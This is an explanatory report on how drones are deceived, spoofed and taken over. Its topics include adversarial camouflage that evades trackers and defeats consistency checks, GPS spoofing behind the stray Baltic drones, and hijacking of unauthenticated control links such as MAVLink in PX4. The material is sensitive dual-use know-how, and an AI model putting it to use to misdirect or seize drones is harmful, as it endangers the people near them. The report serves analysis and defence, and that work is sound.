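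A decoy can be useful even if the enemy eventually recognises it. Russia sends its attack drones with unarmed decoys that carry a reflector to look similar on radar. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) proposes using decoys in a similar way against the whole chain of sensors and software that finds targets, because even a decoy that the software rejects takes up computing time or an analyst's attention. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and runs a company that makes decoys, acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

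### From consumer drones to weapons

FlyTrap exploits a drone's attempt to keep its distance from the person it follows. An attack drone tries to reach its target anyway, so a shrunken box would mostly steer it into the umbrella. The false distance could still do harm if the drone passed the target's position to other drones, as in the Scaleout system described earlier. To protect themselves from an attack drone, the person would need to hide from the detector or move the tracker's box onto something else. Researchers have moved the box with projectors, but Xie and colleagues consider these impractical outdoors because they depend on the ambient light and need a flat surface nearby.

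Surveillance drones are a closer match, but military ones often watch from much farther away. FlyTrap worked at up to 20 metres, the usual limit for consumer drones that follow people, and some umbrellas still had an effect at 30 or 40 metres. Police drones with a powerful zoom can read a number plate from about 250 metres. A zoom lens would enlarge the umbrella's pattern as well as the person, so the attack might still work, but a person that far away is unlikely to notice the drone or know where to point the umbrella. In simulations, the attack still worked with an aiming error of about 10 degrees but lost much of its effect at 30 degrees.

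Secrecy gives military software some protection, since patterns designed against one tracker worked poorly on others. That protection doesn't last once the enemy has captured a drone. Investigators in Ukraine could read the target types stored on a Russian drone's unencrypted computer. An army that recovers the vision model can design a pattern against it, as Xie's team did for MixFormer, though a software update may then make the pattern ineffective.

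Camouflage is also less effective when a person operates the drone. Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) that people still flew battlefield drones remotely, and Humphreys thinks a person can easily recognise a striped lorry. The paint may still help during the search, when one person oversees several drones and looks mainly at what the software flags. It would matter more against drones without an operator, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia that month. If such a drone ranks everything it sees and paint hides the army lorry that would have ranked first, a civilian van could take its place.

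### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several kinds of sensor, such as an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and radar. It should help against printed patterns because a thermal camera records a surface's heat, and black and white ink may look almost uniform in infrared. According to Newdick, the Russian stripes may have little effect on infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) suggests that how well the stripes work depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras and on whether the paint also hides heat.

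Radar or a laser rangefinder would be particularly useful against FlyTrap. If the box implies that the person is 20 metres away but the laser measures 10, the drone can stop. The sensor adds cost and weight, which matters for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars and flies only once.

How much fusion helps also depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose a trick, such as camouflage on a real launcher or a decoy that imitates one, works against the ordinary camera 60 per cent of the time and, independently, against the thermal camera 20 per cent.

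| Rule for attacking | Camouflage saves the launcher | Decoy draws the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras must detect a launcher | 68% | 12% |
| Either camera is enough | 12% | 68% |

If both cameras must agree, a decoy has to fool both, which happens in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of cases. Camouflage then has to fool only one. The chance that it fools neither is 0.4 × 0.8, so it works in 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68 per cent of cases. If a detection by either camera is enough, the two percentages swap. An army that wants to avoid hitting the wrong object should require agreement, although it will miss more real launchers.

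The calculation assumes that the two cameras fail independently, but researchers are working on patterns that fool both at once. *MEC-Patch* (2026) presents one based on emissivity, a measure of how strongly a material gives off heat. A pattern that fooled the ordinary camera every time it fooled the thermal one would raise the 12 per cent to 20. Heat is difficult to control outdoors, though. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), earlier infrared attacks mostly relied on fixed hot or cold patches, whose edges blur and temperatures drift. The paper proposes a surface that adjusts its emissivity to its surroundings, which would be much more complicated to make than a printed umbrella.

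Good decoys already imitate more than the appearance of real equipment. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough, because enemy algorithms will discount it unless it also copies the signals and daily routine of a real aircraft.

### Consistency checks and retraining

A consistency check compares the tracker's output with other information available to the drone. Xie and colleagues tested three existing checks against FlyTrap. PercepGuard checks whether the box has moved and changed shape over the last ten frames as it would around a pedestrian. VOGUES uses a second detector and a program that estimates body posture to check whether the box contains a person. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm.

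| Check | No umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap adapted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

Both checks detected most of the original attacks. The researchers then redesigned the patterns to produce a box with human proportions or a false body posture, and PercepGuard detected almost none of them. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. A drone that stopped its pursuit at every VOGUES alarm would often escape the attack, but anyone with an ordinary umbrella could make it stop. The redesign lowered the attack's digital score by at most about 10 percentage points, and raised it against one tracker.

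The third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. It missed FlyTrap at every setting, even those that raised false alarms during normal tracking, because the box shrinks smoothly and the drone accelerates gently. This test used only a few short simulated flights, so it is weaker evidence. All three checks relied on the camera or on movements the drone made in response to it. A separate distance sensor would be harder to fool with a printed pattern.

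Adversarial training adds correctly labelled deceptive images to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Most of this work concerns models that classify images, and Xie and colleagues know of no version for trackers that follow a single object. They also doubt that blurring or altering each image would help, since the designers of a deceptive pattern can include such changes in their simulations. Another defence, cleaning up each frame before tracking, is too slow for a drone that has to keep its target in view.

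For paint and tyres, the speed of retraining may matter more than the method. Moore argued that soldiers should be able to label new images themselves and retrain a model as soon as they notice a change. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. But training on hurriedly labelled pictures from the front also gives the enemy a chance to poison the data. If a model learns that stripes mean a military lorry, the enemy can paint stripes on a decoy or a civilian lorry.

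Xie's team advises police and security services not to use drones that track people by camera alone in public places until better defences exist, according to heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella*.

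## False satellite signals that redirect drones

A drone has to reach the right area before its camera can look for a target. In the sawmill strike, the first drone navigated partly by satellite signals. An enemy who imitated those signals could have led it to another village without deceiving its camera or altering its software.

### How a receiver calculates its position

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, works in much the same way as its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts, GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time at which the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and calculates

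distance to satellite = speed of light × travel time.

The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so a signal from directly overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the ground. A receiver with a perfect clock could fix its position from three satellites, but a clock error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and the error of its own clock.

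Satellite navigation signals are typically well below the level of background noise when they reach the ground, according to Zmysłowski and Kelner in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Situational Awareness Maps*. A receiver can detect them only by searching for a known pattern. The civilian pattern is public because every phone has to recognise it. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) notes that civilian signals also typically lack encryption and authentication. An adversary can therefore broadcast the same pattern more strongly and with false timing. A shift of only ten millionths of a second changes a measured distance by 3 kilometres.

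Spoofing is sending a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. A jammed receiver loses its position, so the drone's software can detect the problem and switch to another navigation method, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting positions that may look normal. Attackers also combine the two. *New Baltic study finds spoofing surge near Kaliningrad*, a summary of shipborne measurements, describes counterfeit GPS signals alongside jamming of the other three satellite navigation systems, which left receivers with nothing to check the false position against.

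Counterfeit signals from a single antenna all travel the same path to a receiver, so the path delays them equally. The receiver treats this shared delay as an error in its own clock, so every receiver that accepts the signals calculates the same false position, wherever it really is. Ships several kilometres apart can suddenly appear in the same spot, which helps researchers detect spoofing from a distance.

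### From a false position to a wrong course

Suppose a drone is meant to fly due north along a line on the map, and counterfeit signals make its receiver report a position 3 kilometres east of the true one. The autopilot steers west until the reported position is back on the line, so the drone actually flies north 3 kilometres west of the line. If it relies on satellite positions until impact, it hits a point 3 kilometres west of its target.

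A growing error pushes the drone farther off course. If the reported position drifts east by 5 metres every second, the autopilot corrects by moving the drone west at the same rate, or 18 kilometres in an hour.

An attacker who wants to steer a drone this precisely has to know roughly where it is and where it is going. A transmitter that sends every receiver the same fixed position offers much less control. A drone that accepts the position sets a course from that false point to its next waypoint and keeps flying in that direction because it never appears to get closer to the waypoint. The attacker chooses the false point but probably doesn't know the waypoint or where the drone was when it picked up the signal.

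Satellite signals also set clocks. Ramsey Faragher, a British navigation expert, told The Telegraph that false time codes could set a drone's clock forward by ten years, which might make the drone restart or lose control in flight. The Latvian site BB.LV repeated his comments in *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026).

### The Baltic drones of 2026

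In 2026 Ukraine sent hundreds of long-range drones against Ust-Luga, Primorsk and other Russian targets near the Gulf of Finland. Russia's Baltic ports handle nearly 40 per cent of its oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). Many of the drones flew north through Russia, close to its borders with Latvia and Estonia, and some crossed into those countries.

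On 23 March a drone crashed in southern Lithuania. Two days later another came down in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Two more crashed in Finland on 29 March. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) lists nine incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in all of 2025 and at least 15 more by 21 May 2026, though some of these drones were Russian.

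The incident with the greatest political effect took place in Latvia on 7 May. Nobody stopped two drones that crossed the border from Russia, and one struck an empty tank at an oil depot in Rēzekne, nearly 50 kilometres inside the country, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). The defence minister left office three days later, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

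Around noon on 19 May, a drone entered south-eastern Estonia from Russia. A Romanian F-16 serving with NATO shot it down with a single missile at 12:14, DW reported. NATO told Reuters that its Baltic air patrol had never before fired a missile in the alliance's defence. The next day, Lithuanian members of parliament took shelter underground as a drone approached Vilnius.

Allied jets shot down another drone over Latvia on 14 August, and the country's armed forces again blamed Russian electronic warfare (Latvian Ministry of Defence, *Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter jets in Latvian airspace*, 2026).

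### Official claims and independent measurements

Lithuania has given the most specific account of the transmitters. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of its communications regulator, said in May that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He put their range at 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). Russia has frequently denied interfering with navigation.

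Some arithmetic suggests what the 450 kilometres might mean. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a transmitter on the ground can reach. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the height in metres, and the distances for transmitter and receiver add up. For an antenna 100 metres above the ground, the range is

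- to an airliner at 10,000 metres: 41 + 410 ≈ 450 kilometres
- to a drone at 100 metres: 41 + 41 = 82 kilometres.

The Lithuanian figure is therefore plausible for airliners, but the drones that strayed into the Baltic states mostly flew low. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) traces the false signals that send drones off course to the Kaliningrad transmitters. Auvere is about 680 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so these transmitters probably could not have reached the drone there unless Russia had put one on an aircraft. Less powerful equipment along the route is a better explanation. BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a republished BBC Russian Service article, mentions several Russian systems that could do this.

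Researchers have confirmed part of the official account. A team led by Jarosław Cydejko of Gdynia Maritime University used monitoring stations around the Gulf of Gdańsk to trace interference to two places on the Kaliningrad coast, with an accuracy of about a kilometre, according to The Insider. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) searched ships' broadcast positions for cases where at least two ships appeared to jump from the same area to almost exactly the same spot. Between December 2025 and February 2026, it found many such jumps around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. The method raises false alarms, for example near Amsterdam, and it can't identify who sent a signal.

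These studies show that somebody broadcasts counterfeit signals in the region, and the Gdynia measurements show that some of the interference comes from Russian territory, but none of them show that a particular drone received a false position. A flight log from a recovered drone or a recording of the signals along its route would be much better evidence. According to the BBC article, there was no definitive evidence for any explanation as of June.

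Two Estonian investigations reached less certain conclusions than the first official statements. A drone crashed in Estonia in August 2025, and within days the head of the security service said, on "very preliminary data", that Russian jamming had probably diverted it from targets in Russia, as The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* reported. Investigators later concluded that the drone was of Ukrainian origin but could not establish its exact route or whose actions had brought it there, according to ComplexDiscovery. In the second case, a drone incident at Auvere, prosecutors closed the investigation in October 2026 without establishing where the drone came from, because too little of it survived the explosion. They found no sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia (Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in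 Auvere drone incident* (2026)).

### Whether Russia chose the destinations

Ukraine says that Russia deliberately diverts the drones into NATO countries. Its foreign ministry told Reuters it had intelligence to prove this, but did not publish any. Lithuania's foreign minister also calls the diversions deliberate. Russia would have a motive, since the incidents strain Ukraine's relations with its supporters and require almost nothing of Moscow.

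Marek Kohv, of Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, doubts that Russia is using false signals to redirect drones. He told the BBC that some of the drones had landed in random places, and he thinks Russia mainly jams GPS. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers claims of systematic takeover and redirection "likely exaggerated". Only a few of the hundreds of drones in the recent attacks entered the Baltic states. ERR News' *EDF commander* reported that the commander of Estonia's air force thought the drone at Auvere had most likely hit the chimney "completely by chance".

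Chance seems a less likely explanation at the Rēzekne depot, especially since Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that two drones crashed near it, on 7 and 8 May. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian army's centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drones' own software might have picked the depot's tanks because they looked like targets in Russia. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, Russian interference brought the drones to Latvia and Ukrainian software selected the depot, though no one in Russia or Ukraine had chosen it as a target. Restricting the software to attacks inside Russia would not have prevented this if the drones calculated their location from the false signals.

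Russia could also send drones west without intending to target its neighbours. The Telegraph's experts think the false signals make a drone calculate that it is deeper inside Russia than it is, so it turns west. The ship data suggest one way this could happen. Ust-Luga lies west of St Petersburg, so a drone approaching the port from the south that picked up a false position near the city would turn towards Estonia, a few tens of kilometres away. A false position near Kaliningrad would send it in roughly the opposite direction, farther into Russia. Both conclusions depend on the drones receiving the same signals as the ships, which may not happen during an attack.

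The list of incidents can't show whether drones stray west more often than east, because nobody in the West counts the ones that come down in Russia. Bad weather or faulty parts can also send drones off course without any interference. A Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the Baltic border because Russia is reluctant to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this, but if the source is right, a small navigation error could take a drone across the border.

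The drones that reached Lithuania are the hardest to explain. One crashed about 350 kilometres from Russia's Pskov region, on the other side of Belarus, so it must have flown in the wrong direction for a long time or taken a different route from the start.

The evidence that Russian interference pushed many of these drones off course is fairly good, though mostly circumstantial. The public evidence that Russia chose where they came down is weak. Russia may still have noticed that its defences were sending drones into NATO countries and decided not to change those defences.

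### Iran's captured drone and a stranded ship

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that had been flying over Afghanistan near the Iranian border. Iran said it had captured the aircraft by cyber warfare. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*, a textbook chapter on unmanned aircraft, lists GPS spoofing, an intrusion into the control system and physical damage among the two governments' competing explanations. The drone may also have malfunctioned and crash-landed where Iranians found it first.

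Spoofing could have worked in principle. Operators usually give such a drone a set of safe landing sites in case it loses contact. An attacker who cut the control link and supplied false positions might get the drone to land in Iran while its computer calculated that it was over its own runway. But a military drone would normally use encrypted satellite signals, which Iran would have had to block or get around first. Some technical papers nevertheless repeat the Iranian claim as fact. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) does so, citing a website's list of top ten spoofing events. Flight records from the drone, which Iran has, might settle the question.

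A better-documented case of spoofing that sent a vehicle to the wrong place is the MSC Antonia, a 75,000-ton container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues compared its true route with the false one it broadcast. They also analyzed position reports from more than 367,000 vessels in the winter of 2024–25 and found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. The Antonia ran aground in one of these areas five months later. Its crew could check the ship's position using sight, charts and radar, which a cheap drone at night mostly lacks.

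### How Ukraine diverts Russian drones

Ukraine also interferes with the navigation of Russian drones. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports on a visit to a unit near the Belarusian border that helps protect Kyiv. When jammed, some types of drone turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, then move forward again once the jamming stops. By switching the jammer on and off, the soldiers can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

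To do this, the soldiers exploit the drone's programmed response to a lost signal, so they don't need to send it a false position. This method lets them hold the drone in one area but not send it to a place of their choice. The unit has also sent false commands, which is an attack on the control link.

An officer showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment. In the later maps, the drones avoided the position. That can help Ukraine even if no drone crashes, because a longer route uses more fuel. But the officer did not say how many drones were diverted or brought down, and the maps come from the unit that runs the equipment. The article, published on 4 December 2026, has no national figures either, so readers cannot use it to estimate what share of Russian drones Ukraine diverts.

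### Navigating without trusting the signal

Military satellite signals use encrypted patterns that an adversary cannot produce without the key. This makes ordinary spoofing much harder, but an adversary can still jam the signals, or record genuine ones and rebroadcast them with a delay. Each receiver also needs secret keys, and an army that sends hundreds of drones into enemy territory should expect some to be captured intact. Cost also affects how well drones are protected. Mykola Bielieskov, a Ukrainian analyst, said in The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* (2026) that not all of Ukraine's drones have the same protection. The decoys that accompany the armed drones can be easier to spoof and may therefore be more likely to end up in a neighbouring country.

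A directional antenna can filter out counterfeit signals because they usually come from a transmitter near the horizon, while genuine ones arrive from satellites all over the sky. The receiver combines several small antennas so that it picks up almost nothing from chosen directions. An array of eight can block at most seven separate sources, so an enemy can overwhelm it with more transmitters spread along the route. The array also adds weight and expense, and it protects less well against a transmitter on an aircraft overhead.

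Inertial sensors measure a drone's turns and accelerations without any outside signal, so an enemy can't jam or spoof them by radio. But their errors build up. If the drone's heading is wrong by one degree, it drifts about 17 metres off course for every kilometre it flies, or almost 9 kilometres over a 500-kilometre flight. More accurate sensors drift less but cost more. According to the BBC article, sharp manoeuvres to avoid air defences make the errors worse.

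Many long-range drones therefore fly mainly by their own instruments and use satellite positions only for occasional corrections. If the instruments put the drone near Pskov and the satellites put it near Tver, hundreds of kilometres away, the software can ignore the satellites. Gradual deception is harder to detect. Suppose a drone checks its position every ten minutes and rejects any correction of more than a kilometre. False signals that shift the reported position by 900 metres between checks would pass every time, and after an hour the drone would be 5.4 kilometres off course. A lower limit would catch this but might also reject genuine corrections after the drone's instruments have drifted.

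A drone can correct this drift without any radio signal by comparing what its camera sees with stored images of the terrain. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia also carried such a system. The method needs a camera, a fairly powerful computer and up-to-date pictures of the whole route, and night flights also need a thermal camera. It works badly over open water, in fog or cloud, and over snow-covered fields that look alike. The drones bound for Ust-Luga and Primorsk often flew in the dark, and the last part of the route to Primorsk can lie over the Gulf of Finland, where there are few features to match with the stored images.

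## Intercepting or taking over the control link

A drone that ignores false satellite signals may still take orders by radio. In the sawmill strike, the control link let an operator call off the attack. An enemy could have stopped the operator from doing so by blocking the link, or might have turned the drone round by sending commands over it.

### What travels over the link

The operator sends the drone commands, such as a new course, a camera angle or permission to attack. The drone sends back video and status reports, such as its position and battery level. The two directions may use separate radios, so one can be well protected while the other is open to anyone with a receiver.

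The table ranks four attacks on an unprotected radio link, from easiest to hardest.

| Attack | What the enemy needs | What protects the link |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | A receiver within range | Encryption |
| Blocking the link | A strong enough transmitter | A radio that resists noise, or a cable |
| Replaying or inserting a command | One message that the drone accepts | Authentication, with a check that the message is new |
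| Holding full control | A steady supply of accepted commands, and a way to keep the operator out | The same |

If the link has good encryption, watching the video becomes much harder than blocking it. Blocking needs only noise, and the jammer is often closer to the drone than the operator is. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1 kilometre from the drone reaches it with a signal 100 times stronger than that of an equally powerful operator's transmitter 10 kilometres away.

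Taking full control is the hardest attack to sustain because the enemy must continuously see where the drone is going, send commands it accepts and stop the real operator from reconnecting. A single false command can still do a lot of damage if it switches off the motors.

### Why encryption isn't enough

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Authentication lets the drone check that a message came from its operator and that nobody changed it on the way. A link can have either one without the other.

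Suppose a link has encryption but no authentication. Every evening the operator sends an encrypted command to return to base. An enemy records the transmission and watches the drone turn round. The enemy can't read the recording but can broadcast it the next morning. The drone will turn round again if the key hasn't changed and the drone doesn't check whether the message is new.

With some kinds of encryption, an enemy can also alter a message without reading it. Suppose a command is a single bit, 0 for "turn left" and 1 for "turn right". The operator's radio encrypts it with a secret key bit, flipping the command if the key bit is 1 and leaving it alone if the key bit is 0. An enemy who sees the encrypted bit can't tell whether it means left or right, but if the enemy flips it, the drone will decrypt the opposite command. Doing this by radio is difficult because the enemy has to stop the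 original message from arriving.

To authenticate a command, the operator's radio uses a secret key to calculate a short code, or tag, from the command and a message number. The drone makes the same calculation and rejects the command if the tags differ or if it has already seen that number. This stops both replayed commands and commands with flipped bits. A 48-bit tag has about 281 trillion possible values, so an enemy sending 1,000 guesses a second would need nearly 9,000 years to try them all.

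An enemy can still listen to a link that has authentication but no encryption. Neither authentication nor encryption protects against jamming, or against an enemy who has stolen the key or broken into the operator's computer.

### Insurgents watch American drone video

In December 2008, American forces captured a Shiite militant in Iraq whose laptop contained video from US drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* (2009). The drones, which included Predators used for surveillance and missile strikes, transmitted their video without encryption, so militants could watch it with a commercial program that cost as little as $25.95.

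A senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants could jam the drones or take control of them (Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*). This is plausible, because they could receive the video without sending anything to the aircraft. The breach was still useful to them, because anyone who recognised their own house in the video would know to leave.

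The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Intercepting Predator Video* that the Pentagon had known about the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. Senior officers reportedly dismissed the risk in 2004 (De Luce, 2009, *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*). But Schneier thinks it naive to ridicule them, because although encrypting video is easy, managing the keys is harder.

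Suppose 40 drones serve 500 ground teams, any of which may need to see over the next hill at short notice. If all the drones share one key, an enemy who captures one team's receiver can watch every feed until the army has changed the key in all the other receivers. If each drone has its own key and the keys change daily, every team needs 40 new keys each morning. A team with yesterday's keys sees nothing, perhaps during a firefight. An army might reasonably prefer to let the enemy watch some of the video. The same argument is much weaker for commands, because far fewer people need to send them and a forged command can crash the aircraft.

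The case is weak evidence about large military drones today. The American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 generally have robust encryption and secure data links, according to Zeniewski's Janes feature *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*. Most consumer drones have only rudimentary protection, and armies have adapted large numbers of them to spot artillery targets and drop bombs.

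### Taking over a police drone

Nils Rodday, a security specialist at IBM, showed in 2016 that an outsider could take full control of a professional drone that cost about €25,000 and that emergency services across Europe used. He needed less than $40 of hardware and could work from up to two kilometres away, according to The Register's *Hacker reveals $40 attack that steals police drones from 2km away* (2016).

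The radio link between the aircraft and its ground unit had no encryption. Rodday could intercept messages between the two, add his own commands and block the operator from reconnecting. He could instead have let the operator's messages through, but guessed that most attackers would steal the drone.

The radio chip already had an encryption function that would have prevented the attack, but nobody had used it, according to IBTimes UK's *Police drones can be hacked and stolen from 2km away*. Encryption helps even without separate authentication, because a command that an outsider makes up without the key will usually decrypt to nonsense. The drone could still be vulnerable to replayed or altered commands, depending on how the chip encrypts.

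Rodday's demonstration is good evidence about that drone, but he tested only one model, from a manufacturer he didn't name. He told EIT, the European institute behind his master's programme, that many makers use similar technology and that many had probably not fixed such flaws. That was a guess, and he didn't know whether the tested drone's manufacturer had followed all his advice.

### A hobbyist protocol without a lock

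In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that MAVLink, a widely used protocol for messages between drones and their ground stations, doesn't require authentication by default. PX4, a free flight-control program, uses MAVLink. DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* calls PX4 one of the most popular programs of its kind and reports that the aviation security company Cyviation found the problem.

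PX4 can reject commands that lack a valid cryptographic signature, but only if the owner turns this check on. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the MAVLink connection can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone's computer. With that access, an intruder could change how the drone works as well as steer it. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), rates its possible technical impact as "total" but lists no known exploitation.

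It is less clear how many military drones this affects. Fixed Intel's *PX4 Autopilot*, an automatically compiled copy of CISA's warning, lists the defence industry among the sectors concerned but names no weapon. The version it lists is a simulator build, but the missing check is in how the software handles messages, so real drones with the same setting are probably vulnerable to the same attack.

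An attacker also has to reach the connection. If an army sends MAVLink messages through a separate military radio that encrypts and authenticates everything, an outsider can't get a message to PX4. The weakness would then matter mainly if an enemy had got into the ground station or another machine on the same network. A volunteer workshop that puts PX4 on a cheap airframe with an ordinary radio doesn't have that protection.

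Switching on the check can itself cause failures. If a soldier loads the wrong key into a ground station, the drone will reject its own operator's commands. Crews who swap controllers and aircraft under fire may well decide that they are more likely to lose a drone this way than to an enemy takeover.

Counter-drone equipment designed to land a drone rather than jam it has to exploit vulnerabilities like these. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes one general approach, in which an attacker jams the link until the drone loses its controller, then pairs the drone with a different one. Landing a drone is easier than flying it home, since many drones have a built-in landing command and one accepted message may be enough. But a device that works on a popular consumer model may have no effect on a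 homemade drone with a different radio, or on the same model after a software update. A buyer should ask which models the device works on and when it was last tested.

### Jamming and false commands in Ukraine

Jamming is routine on both sides in Ukraine. The officer whose unit keeps Russian drones circling near the Belarusian border told Laichter and Moroziuk that it is like drowning out the enemy's song. The simplest method is to use a very large speaker, but if the listener can still pick out the words of a fast rapper, playing another rapper at the same speed works better. A drone's receiver has more trouble separating the real signal from interference that resembles it than from plain noise.

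His soldiers also work close to the front, near Pokrovsk and Kupiansk, some carrying the equipment on their backs. They have to identify unfamiliar signals themselves, try out countermeasures and pass on what works.

Besides jamming drones, the unit impersonated the Russian operator. For a time it exploited a command that tells a drone to reconnect to its controller. The drone dropped its original connection, failed to make a new one and, according to the officer, fell to the ground.

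If the account is right, that type of drone accepted an important command without properly checking who had sent it, which is a serious weakness in a military link in 2026. The unit inserted a command, the third attack in the table, but did not fly the drones anywhere. The result was the same as from successful jamming.

The evidence is a first-hand account by the people who did it, with no flight log, signal recording or count of the drones that fell. Evidence of a full takeover would have to show more than a crash, such as an undamaged landing at a place the enemy chose, or commands in the drone's log that its owner never sent. Even an intact aircraft may not prove a takeover, as the dispute over Iran's captured RQ-170 shows.

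Armies also have good reason to hide a successful takeover, because an enemy that learned of it would look for the flaw and fix it. The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told the same reporters that "any advantage you get is temporary". The reporters write that the officer's unit exploited the reconnection command "for a time", which suggests that it no longer works. Because of this secrecy, public reports may undercount takeovers. They may also exaggerate them, since a unit that brings down a drone by luck can easily credit its own skill.

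### Replacing the radio with a cable

Many units now control drones through a fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, overhear or imitate. The drone unwinds a thin glass thread behind it, which carries commands and video as light. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

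Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026)). Average monthly deliveries therefore rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. Units had been short of drones before this increase, and in January an officer in the National Guard's Khartiia unit said that direct state supply met at most about a third of demand (Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026)).

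Russia uses the cables too. In November 2026, an adviser to Ukraine's president reported that Russian forces were flying more Molniya drones on fibre in several sectors, at about 50 metres, where they are hard to detect (NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026)). Unlike the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, the cable version lets an operator see what the drone is about to hit and steer it away.

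The cable limits how far a drone can fly. Ukraine's commander-in-chief has described fibre-optic drones with a range of 20 kilometres (Ukrinform's *CinC Syrskyi*). A Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*), but a drone may not be able to carry that much fibre and still do its job. Standard telecommunications fibre, about a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating, weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres weigh about 1.4 kilograms and 100 kilometres about 7, not counting the reel. That weight takes the place of explosives or batteries.

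The reel also has to hold enough fibre for the drone's whole path, not just the distance to the target. A drone that circles a wood to look for a hidden vehicle uses up cable. A pilot who turns sharply around a building or flies back through trees risks snagging the thread, and if it breaks, the pilot loses the video and control of the drone. The enemy can also cut the thread or follow it back towards the crew, though by then there may be many threads to choose from. The commander of the National Guard has shown trees and fields along the front covered in used Russian fibre, which he compared to a spider's web (Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*).

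Crews have also had to carry more equipment, often taking three to five ground stations to their positions because different makers' systems were incompatible. In April the defence ministry announced tests of a common station (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* (2026)). Fibre became scarce as companies built AI data centres. One Ukrainian firm reported a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*.

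Controlling a drone by cable makes a remote takeover extremely difficult, because an intruder would have to tap or splice a hair-thin cable while the drone was in the air. The cable doesn't protect the operator's computer, or a drone that also receives satellite signals.

### AI finds weaknesses in cryptography

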